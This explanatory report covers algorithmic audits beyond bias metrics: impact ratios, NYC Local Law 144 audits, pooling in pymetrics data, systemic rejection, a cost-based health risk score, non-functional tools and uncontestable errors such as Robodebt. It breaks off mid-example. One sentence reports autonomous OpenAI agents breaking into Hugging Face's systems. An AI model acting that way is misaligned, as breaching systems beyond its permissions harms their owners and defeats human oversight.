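# Which harms algorithmic audits should cover beyond bias metrics, and how the criteria are chosen

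## What an algorithmic audit is and what a bias metric measures

An algorithmic audit is a systematic check of whether an algorithmic system meets stated expectations. The system might rank job applications, select benefit claims for fraud checks or answer questions as a chatbot. *Auditing AI* (Marquand House Collective, MIT Press, 2026) defines an audit similarly, as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims, expectations or standards that bear on an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026).

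That wording does not limit an audit to differences between demographic groups. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, runs a laboratory that recently compared thousands of chatbot answers about abortion with the law of each US state. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) reports that the answers were right about 78% of the time on average, but only 44% of the time for North Dakota, against 99% for Vermont. The expectation in that audit was that people should get correct legal information.

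The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled understanding of the term "algorithmic audit". Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) say in *AI auditing* that an audit needs a specific target, articulated expectations, the aim of holding someone to account, and an assessor separate from the team that built the system. They divide the work into four stages, in which auditors discover which harms to look for, identify the standards they will apply, analyse the system's performance and communicate the result. Most of the argument about bias metrics concerns the choice of harms and standards, which comes before any measurement.

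### Who audits, and what they examine

In an internal audit, the owner's staff examine the system. In a commissioned audit, the owner or a customer hires an outside firm. Independent external auditors, such as academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators, have no contract with the owner.

The literature labels auditors inconsistently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls an audit by the developer's staff first-party, one by a contractor second-party, and one by an organisation without a contract third-party. Yet *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives as an example of a third-party audit a study that Facebook commissioned from a non-profit on how the company's entry into Myanmar affected human rights there. Birhane and colleagues class every auditor with a contract as internal, even the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires.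 Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, most of whom work for an audit firm, count a paid auditor as external if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest (*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024). The same consultancy report could therefore be labelled second-party, third-party, internal or external, so it is more informative to know who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication.

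Who conducts an audit affects what it examines. Internal auditors can have good access and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), for example, describes a unit that tells the board whether the company's governance and risk controls work. But Raji and colleagues observe that internal auditors sometimes turn to concerns that are easy to measure. Critics have faulted Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue for focusing on fairness while giving less attention to privacy, misinformation and whether the product was valid.

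Outside auditors can choose their own questions, but they often lack access to internal information. Even investigators whom a company invites in can face tight limits. After autonomous OpenAI agents recently broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the three had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

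An auditor may examine the model, the application that contains it, or the organisation around both. *Auditing large language models* (2023) treats audits of models and applications as tests of performance, and audits of governance as reviews of process. For a hiring tool, a model audit would run the scoring program on test résumés. An application audit would follow what happens after an employer sets a cut-off and a recruiter reads the ranking. A governance audit would examine who approved the tool and what the firm does with complaints.

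What an audit tests can decide its finding. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face-recognition product on members of Congress and got 28 false matches to police mugshots. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that it should have used the 99% threshold the company recommended for public safety work. Testing the software at its recommended setting and testing the product as customers receive it can both be sound and still leave opposite impressions. Measurement so far has focused mainly on the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which over 57% of the measures proposed for responsible AI addressed the model and only 3% addressed the full system.

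An impact assessment is a documented forecast of a system's effects, usually written by the organisation that builds or uses the system. Laws and policies sometimes call it an audit too, but Lam and colleagues distinguish the two by their output. An audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on, while an assessment may end in an open-ended, prioritised list of risks. Raji and colleagues add that an assessment can cover more, including the trade-offs behind a decision to release a system. A harm-based audit, whose criteria come from the ways a system could hurt people, is meant to combine that breadth with a determination.

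### Comparing groups

A bias audit compares a system's outcomes or errors between demographic groups. In hiring, the usual metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

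That result is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, part of US federal guidelines from 1978 printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different rate of selection. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The commission had said beforehand that this would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, the National Law Review reported. The ratio is also used outside the federal guidelines, in the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated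 hiring tools.

Because the figure is a ratio, it doesn't show how many people advance. A tool that advanced five men and four women out of the same 200 applicants would also score 0.8. Some auditors instead report the difference between the rates, which Goyal and colleagues call the demographic parity gap. That gap is 0.1 for the first tool and 0.01 for the second. Neither number measures whether the people selected could do the job.

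Error-rate comparison looks at how often a system is wrong about each group, so the auditor has to find out which decisions were correct. Suppose a system flags benefit claims as fraudulent, and investigators later establish which claims were honest. If it flagged 10 of 100 honest claimants in one group and 20 of 100 in another, its false-positive rates are 10% and 20%, and honest members of the second group were twice as likely to be wrongly accused. The auditor can make the same comparison for frauds that the system missed. Vecchione and colleagues trace the appeal of this approach to the intuition that everyone is entitled to an equally accurate assessment, even if people from different groups may not be entitled to the same outcomes.

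Outcome and error comparisons can conflict when groups cheat at different rates. Suppose the fraud system catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in each of two groups. In group A, 50 of 100 claimants cheat, so it flags 40 cheats and 5 honest people. In group B, 20 of 100 cheat, so it flags 16 cheats and 8 honest people. The error rates match, but the system flags 45% of group A and 24% of group B. A flag is also correct 89% of the time in group A and only 67% of the time in group B.

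In general, let p be the share of cheats in a group, t the share of cheats that the system catches, and f the share of honest people that it flags. The flag rate is pt + (1 − p)f, and the share of flags that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). When two groups differ in p but share the same t and f, their flag rates are equal only if t = f, meaning the system cannot tell cheats from honest people. Their flags are equally reliable only if f = 0, meaning the system flags no honest people. To equalize the flag rates in the example, the agency would have to flag more people in group B or fewer in group A, which would make the groups' error rates differ. Because these measures conflict, an auditor who chooses one of them is taking a position on what fairness requires.

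### From a measure to a harm

Discussions of audits often conflate measures, criteria and thresholds. A measure is a number or rating that describes one property of a system, such as the 10% of honest claimants whom the fraud system flags. An audit criterion is the standard against which the auditor judges a measure or a practice. "The system flags at most 1% of honest claimants" is a criterion, and 1% is its threshold, the value that determines whether the criterion is met. A criterion can also have no number, such as "every flagged claimant can appeal before payments stop." Lam and colleagues require criteria that let auditors reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain.

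A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here it might be a high rate of false accusations, made worse if each flag stops a payment automatically. The harm is the adverse effect on someone's life, for example a family that cannot pay its rent and loses its home. (How to define such an effect is itself a matter of dispute.)

The hazard, the measure and the harm are only loosely linked. If caseworkers check every flag with care, the hazard may persist for years and hurt hardly anyone. A great deal of harm can also occur when the measure looks reassuring. If the system flags 10% of honest claimants in every group, an auditor who compares false-positive rates will find no disparity, but the system will still falsely accuse 10,000 of every 100,000 honest claimants.

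### How discrimination became the centre

Algorithms were audited for unfair competition before they were audited for race or sex discrimination. American Airlines developed a booking system called SABRE in 1960, and rival airlines later noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results. They compiled evidence, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". American's president had openly defended the practice, testifying that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system (quoted in HASTAC's *Auditing AI*, 2026).

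The method that most people now associate with the word "audit" has another origin, which Vecchione and colleagues trace to American civic groups that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document race relations. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large field experiments in which testers looked for homes, and the results showed widespread discrimination against Black renters and buyers. Employment researchers later sent out fictitious résumés. In the best-known study, they answered over 1,300 job advertisements with résumés under names that suggested different races, and the supposedly Black applicants got fewer callbacks. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and found that it tended to rate white defendants as lower risk than Black ones, as Guillaud (2026) recounts in *Auditer l'IA*.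 An audit called Gender Shades then examined face recognition. Until then, Raji and colleagues write, the US government's regular tests of such software had not measured demographic differences, and so had missed that it could misidentify Asian and African American people as much as 100 times as often as white men.

The résumé experiments varied only the sign of race, to show that employers treated otherwise identical candidates differently. Many high-stakes algorithms do not take race or sex as a direct input, so most of their auditors compare outcomes or accuracy between groups as they find them. Algorithmic auditing kept the concern with discrimination even where it dropped the experimental method. Discrimination was also covered by established law and, in hiring, had a ready-made threshold, which was true of few other complaints about software.

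There is a reasonable case for limiting audits to what auditors can state precisely. Lam and colleagues favour a narrow scope because it allows others to measure and compare the quality of audits. Raji and colleagues warn that audits of companies' environmental and social conduct, which cover everything from global warming to executive pay, risk becoming "cheap talk" because nobody is sure what they certify. But a comparison between groups would never reveal the 10,000 honest claimants, so audits also need to examine other harms, which raises the question of how to choose them.

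## What bias audits of hiring tools have found and missed

Bias audits have been tested most fairly in hiring. New York City has enforced a law requiring them since July 2023, and employers must publish the results, so researchers have been able to collect and read more than a hundred audits. Another team obtained four years of decisions from a single vendor of screening software, which let them check what an auditor misses by calculating one ratio across all of a vendor's customers.

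### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars an employer from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool and what it will assess at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

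The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out how auditors must calculate impact ratios in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor uses each group's selection rate if the tool selects candidates, or its "scoring rate" if the tool scores them. The scoring rate is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor must calculate the ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor can leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include the group's numbers and the auditor's reason for excluding it.

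The audits do not have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool predicts how well people do the job. Neither the law nor the rule sets a pass mark or mentions the four-fifths threshold. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers for employers, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a different city agency handles complaints under the city's own anti-discrimination laws.

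In one of the department's worked examples, an imaginary employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 16 Hispanic men, 12 score above the median, but only 3 of 12 Asian women do, so the Asian women's impact ratio is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. Even with a ratio this low, Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using the tool once it had published the figure, and nobody would have to show that "culture fit" is related to the work.

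Employers also decide whether the law covers their software. Under the rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. A company that gives an algorithm's score 30% of the weight and an interview 35% could conclude that it needs no audit. Software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is outside the law because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Although the notice to candidates must explain how to request an alternative selection process, the employer doesn't have to provide one.

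### How the city has enforced it

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), an early study of whether employers were obeying the law, checked 391 employers. A later and larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), gives the count as 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers do not establish widespread disobedience, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

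The department could have found out but was poorly equipped to do so. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told a City Council committee that the department she then led had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous administration had provided no new resources for the work. She added that the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

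In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general information line, with questions about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, reports that one operator advised the caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Because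 most test calls did not reach the department, the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material, they found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and method, and how employers had posted the results. The department had taken its 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so neither count covers employers that published nothing.

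Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office. But it said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to investigate all 17 potential violations, which therefore remain unconfirmed.

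Enforcement may now be getting tougher. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from the department in general. In May 2026 a council member proposed an office within the department to receive complaints about AI. The rule itself has not visibly changed, as the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still listed only the 2023 version in August 2026.

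### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no register, so the team searched employers' careers pages, privacy policies and job descriptions, then auditors' websites, where one audit often led to others. Because some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, the team began saving permanent copies. Six people spent hundreds of hours on the work and found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies were among the employers with reports in the collection.

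In 53% of the audits, the disparity between groups was large enough to put at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found 96% of individual ratios above 0.8 in their smaller collection of audits. The two figures differ partly because one audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is low.

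Some of the low ratios will be due to chance. In the department's own example of a résumé-screening tool, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. These women make up less than 1% of the sample, so the auditor could have left their ratio out. In the real audits, auditors often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants under this exclusion, so the public learned less about these small groups than about larger ones.

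A bigger difficulty is that auditors often don't know applicants' race or sex. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given this information, and in several they far outnumbered those who had. The department forbids auditors to infer it. To see how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the best and worst cases for each group's selection rate. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x further applicants are of unknown race. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between s / (n + x), if the tool had rejected all of them, and (s + x) / (n + x), if it had selected all of them.

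For example, if a tool selected 45 of 100 known Black applicants and 50% of the most selected group, the published ratio would be 0.9. If another 50 applicants were of unknown race and all of them were Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, and the ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below the 0.8 threshold. The method is extreme, because the applicants with missing data cannot all belong to every group at once. If they instead had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could be below the threshold. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate of people whose race or sex is unknown, which the law does not require.

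About 16% of the audit reports relied on "test data" instead of data from real applicants. The rule allows this when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, but the department has set no requirements for the test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios have no bearing on how the tool treats applicants. In another report, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

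Even real data can mislead for tools that give scores, because the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median, and few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men and 5 are women, the ratio at that cut-off is 5/15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores and disclosing the cut-offs that employers use.

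Bias audits appeal largely because their formula is precise, but that precision has not by itself produced comparable results. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides by the highest rate. The auditors had disagreed about which groups were eligible to be the highest. When the US Chamber of Commerce testified in October 2026 on a package of AI bills before the City Council, it asked for "clear, objective, publicly available standards" before any enforcement (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The impact ratio ought to be a model of such a standard, so auditors of harms that are harder to quantify should expect more trouble of this kind.

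The law sets a minimum, and auditors may examine more, but nearly all stopped at the required categories. Some vendors and auditors nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor reported a failure.

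### How pooling hides a disparity

An employer can rely on an audit of data from many employers if the employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The data can come from hiring for different types of jobs. Readers may therefore find it hard to tell whose decisions an audit describes. JetBlue, Pfizer, Burlington and Citizens all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. That may be lawful, but an applicant to JetBlue can learn little from such an audit about the results of JetBlue's own use of the tool.

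Pooling applicants across jobs can also hide a disparity. Suppose one vendor screens applicants for a finance job and a warehouse job, and each job draws 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y.

| | Finance | Warehouse | Both jobs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X selected | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group Y selected | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Lowest impact ratio | 0.60 (group X) | 0.71 (group Y) | 1.0 |

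Both jobs fall below the four-fifths threshold, but they favor opposite groups, and the pooled ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the finance job pays three times as much, the pooled ratio hides group X's reduced access to higher pay.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that something similar had happened in practice. It uses data from pymetrics, a vendor whose customers send applicants to play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each customer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers treated the others as rejected, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at the others. The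 data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Across all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, well above the threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

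Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, which they argue is how the rule was meant to work under the federal guidelines. They counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. To test the gap, they divided the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error and required a result of at least 1.96. In the finance job above, the overall selection rate is 0.4, so the result is (0.5 − 0.3) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 2.9, and the job would count as showing adverse impact. With only ten applicants from each group, the same selection rates would give about 0.9, which is below the threshold. Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

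Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.62%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Without the correction, the number would have been 136. Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to these 82 positions, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in the affected positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. These disparities occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

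The adverse impact in these figures can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Only 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers also applied an American rule to a worldwide pool, in which 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave no country. Pymetrics is one vendor with an unusual method, so the share of affected positions may be quite different for software that reads résumés.

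Pooling positions to calculate ratios can hide disparities that separate ratios reveal. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of the disparities. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators calculate ratios for each position, and note that the city's guidance seems to tell auditors to do the opposite. In the department's résumé-screening example, a vendor gives the auditor data from several employers, and the auditor produces a single set of ratios.

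Many positions attract too few applicants for a reliable separate ratio. More than half of the 1,746 positions dropped out of the analysis for Black applicants. Pooling can also create a disparity where no employer has one. If the selection rate is 20% for every group in a finance job and 60% for every group in a warehouse job, a group that mostly applies for the finance job will have a lower pooled rate than one that mostly applies for the warehouse job. Reporting both separate and pooled ratios, with the number of applicants behind each, can help readers notice either problem.

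The evidence from hiring so far mostly supports improving bias audits. Auditors could report ratios for each position and the employer's cut-off, stop accepting invented scores, and show how much missing data could change a ratio. The city could keep a register and check it. These changes would all keep the comparison between groups, which, when done more carefully, exposed what pymetrics's pooled ratios had hidden.

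### Rejection by every employer

Other failures would remain even after all of those repairs. If ten employers each select exactly half of the men and half of the women who apply, every impact ratio is 1.0. If the employers decide independently, a person who applies to all ten has about one chance in a thousand of being rejected by all of them (0.5 to the tenth power). If all ten use the same model and cut-off, they all reject the same half of the applicants. The impact ratios are identical in both cases, for each employer and for all ten pooled.

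Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome systemic rejection, and they suspected it would follow from algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers rely on the same or similar software. At pymetrics it arose fairly directly, because the company stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days, so people carried the same results from one employer to the next. Forty-two of its models served more than one company. Few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, but different models could still weigh the same results in similar ways.

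Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance even if employers decide independently, so the researchers estimated how often this would happen. If an applicant applies to k positions and position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, independent decisions would reject that person everywhere with probability (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ). The researchers calculated this for each person from the positions they had applied to, then averaged the results. As a rough guide, pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, and four independent rejections at that rate would happen to about 3% of people. But about 10% of those who applied to four positions received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4% is about 21 people, but the observed rate exceeded the chance rate at every number of applications the researchers examined.

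It is less certain that shared software is to blame. Perhaps some applicants suited few of the jobs, and any competent recruiters would also have rejected them for the rest. Bommasani and colleagues answer with data from an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies that did not all use one vendor's software. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched the chance baseline. However, the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing. This removed the differences in quality that might lead independent recruiters to reject the same people, so a match with chance was to be expected. The comparison shows that the baseline works when applicants are alike, but not how often human recruiters would reject the same real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge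 that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants could have been recommended for other jobs. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of past applicants through its other models, and obtained usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each of the 939 would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Applying more widely would therefore have helped, but less than if the models' decisions had been independent. When the simulated applicants chose among jobs related to those they had actually sought, they had to apply to 25 before fewer than 0.1% were rejected everywhere, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

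How much this hurt the applicants is unknown, because about 84% of them applied to only one pymetrics position and the data do not include jobs they sought through other channels, where they may have done well. For those who did not, the researchers cite evidence that long unemployment drains savings, damages health and makes the next interview harder to get. They have no claim if the ratio is 1.0, because the tool then rejects applicants of every race and both sexes at the same rate.

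To identify applicants whom every employer has rejected, an auditor has to follow the same person from one employer to another. The vendor has the records to do that, but no single employer does. New York City's Local Law 144 already allows an auditor to use a vendor's pooled data, and if those data included an anonymous identifier for each applicant, the auditor could count these people. But the city's rule requires only rates for groups, and the law makes the employer responsible for having an audit, even though it can see only its own rejections.

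## Harms that comparing groups does not reveal

When ten employers use the same software, it can reject the same applicant for all ten jobs even if every impact ratio is 1.0. Systems outside hiring can also treat groups alike and still predict the wrong thing, predict nothing useful, leave people no way to correct mistakes, or serve a wrongful purpose.

### A model that predicted the wrong thing

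American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using an academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

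The algorithm did not use race as an input. It used one year's insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the next year, on the reasoning that the sickest people cost the most. As a forecast of cost, it treated Black and white patients almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "by this metric, one could call the algorithm unbiased."

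Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they were roughly 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would have calculated an impact ratio of about 0.63 for white patients and investigated possible bias against them.

The researchers then found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in medical costs, probably because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors, and because some doctors treated them differently. The model was "competently predicting the wrong thing" (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*),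 since an accurate forecast of cost would underestimate how sick Black patients were.

The study's best-known figure is a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that involved no new model, though Ragnedda and Ruiu present it as the effect of a better target. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also trained new models on different targets. The top-scoring 3% of patients was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Changing the target from total cost to flare-ups therefore nearly doubled the Black share, a much smaller increase than in the simulation.

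The same experiment points to a harm that does not depend on race. The patients ranked in the top 3% by the cost model had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions in the test data, while those ranked there by the chronic-conditions model had 14.8%, about 40% more. A hospital with only white patients that relied on predicted cost would probably still have sent its nurses to many of the wrong people, and an auditor would have had no racial groups to compare. Whether they were the wrong people depends on the program's purpose. The cost model's top 3% accounted for more of the spending (16.5%, against 12.1%), and the researchers accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for a program meant partly to save money.

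### Tools that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that much of the debate about AI ethics skips the question of whether a product works at all. Fairness researchers often study how much accuracy a developer must give up to treat groups equally, which assumes that the product is accurate to begin with. Raji, Kumar and colleagues write that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention how the vendor validated the product.

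A useless tool passes most group comparisons. Suppose a hiring program picks half of the applicants at random. It selects about half of every group, so the impact ratios are close to 1.0. It also selects about half of the capable applicants and half of the incapable ones in every group, so the error rates match. This is the t = f case from the earlier fraud example.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspects that some products on the market are close to this. He knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its scores predict job performance. Bavarian journalists tested one video-interview tool, Retorio, and found that it gave the same video a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. Their test covered only one product, and without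 validity audits it is unknown how many of the others work.

Narayanan argues that a random hiring tool does harm even if it treats every group alike, because it demeans people to make them perform for a machine and guess what will score well. He concedes that ordinary interviews are not very effective either, so an employer may lose little by switching. But employers use these tools mostly for retail and call-centre jobs, he adds, so the burden falls on people with low incomes. If many employers use the same tool, its quirks can also lead to systemic rejection.

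Raji and colleagues looked for failures outside hiring in a public database of incidents involving algorithms. They reviewed more than 800 cases, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted these by cause. Some products were built for an impossible task, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, broke down in conditions the developer did not foresee, or never had the abilities the vendor advertised. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced this classification in its discussion of general-purpose AI. Because the collection contains only failures, it cannot be used to estimate how common failures are among systems in use.

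One case began when British journalists discovered that some international students had paid others to sit their English tests. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for more cheating, and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office, which had no expertise to check the results, began cancelling the visas of people with invalid tests. Experts later estimated the software's error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates applied to the roughly 34,000 invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 people would have been wrongly accused. Comparing the accusation rates of men and women would not have narrowed that range.

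### Errors that people cannot contest

About 12,500 people appealed against the immigration decisions that followed the English tests, and 3,600 won, though few did so by disproving the allegation itself. How much harm an error does depends heavily on whether someone can get it corrected. Raji and colleagues therefore class the lack of a working appeal as a missing safety feature, in the same category as the flaw in a smoke detector that people could accidentally switch off by waving a hand.

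People can have a right to appeal and still have no effective way to challenge a decision. Idaho used a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The formula's developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors. Some recipients' allowances fell drastically. According to an account that Raji and colleagues quote, the officials who reviewed appeals would say it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result.

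Australia's Robodebt scheme did this kind of harm on a national scale. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to recover benefits from people it believed had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. An automated process divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. The department demanded repayment from those who could not.

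Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the process assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. To show that she reported correctly, she has to produce payslips or bank statements, possibly from years before, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

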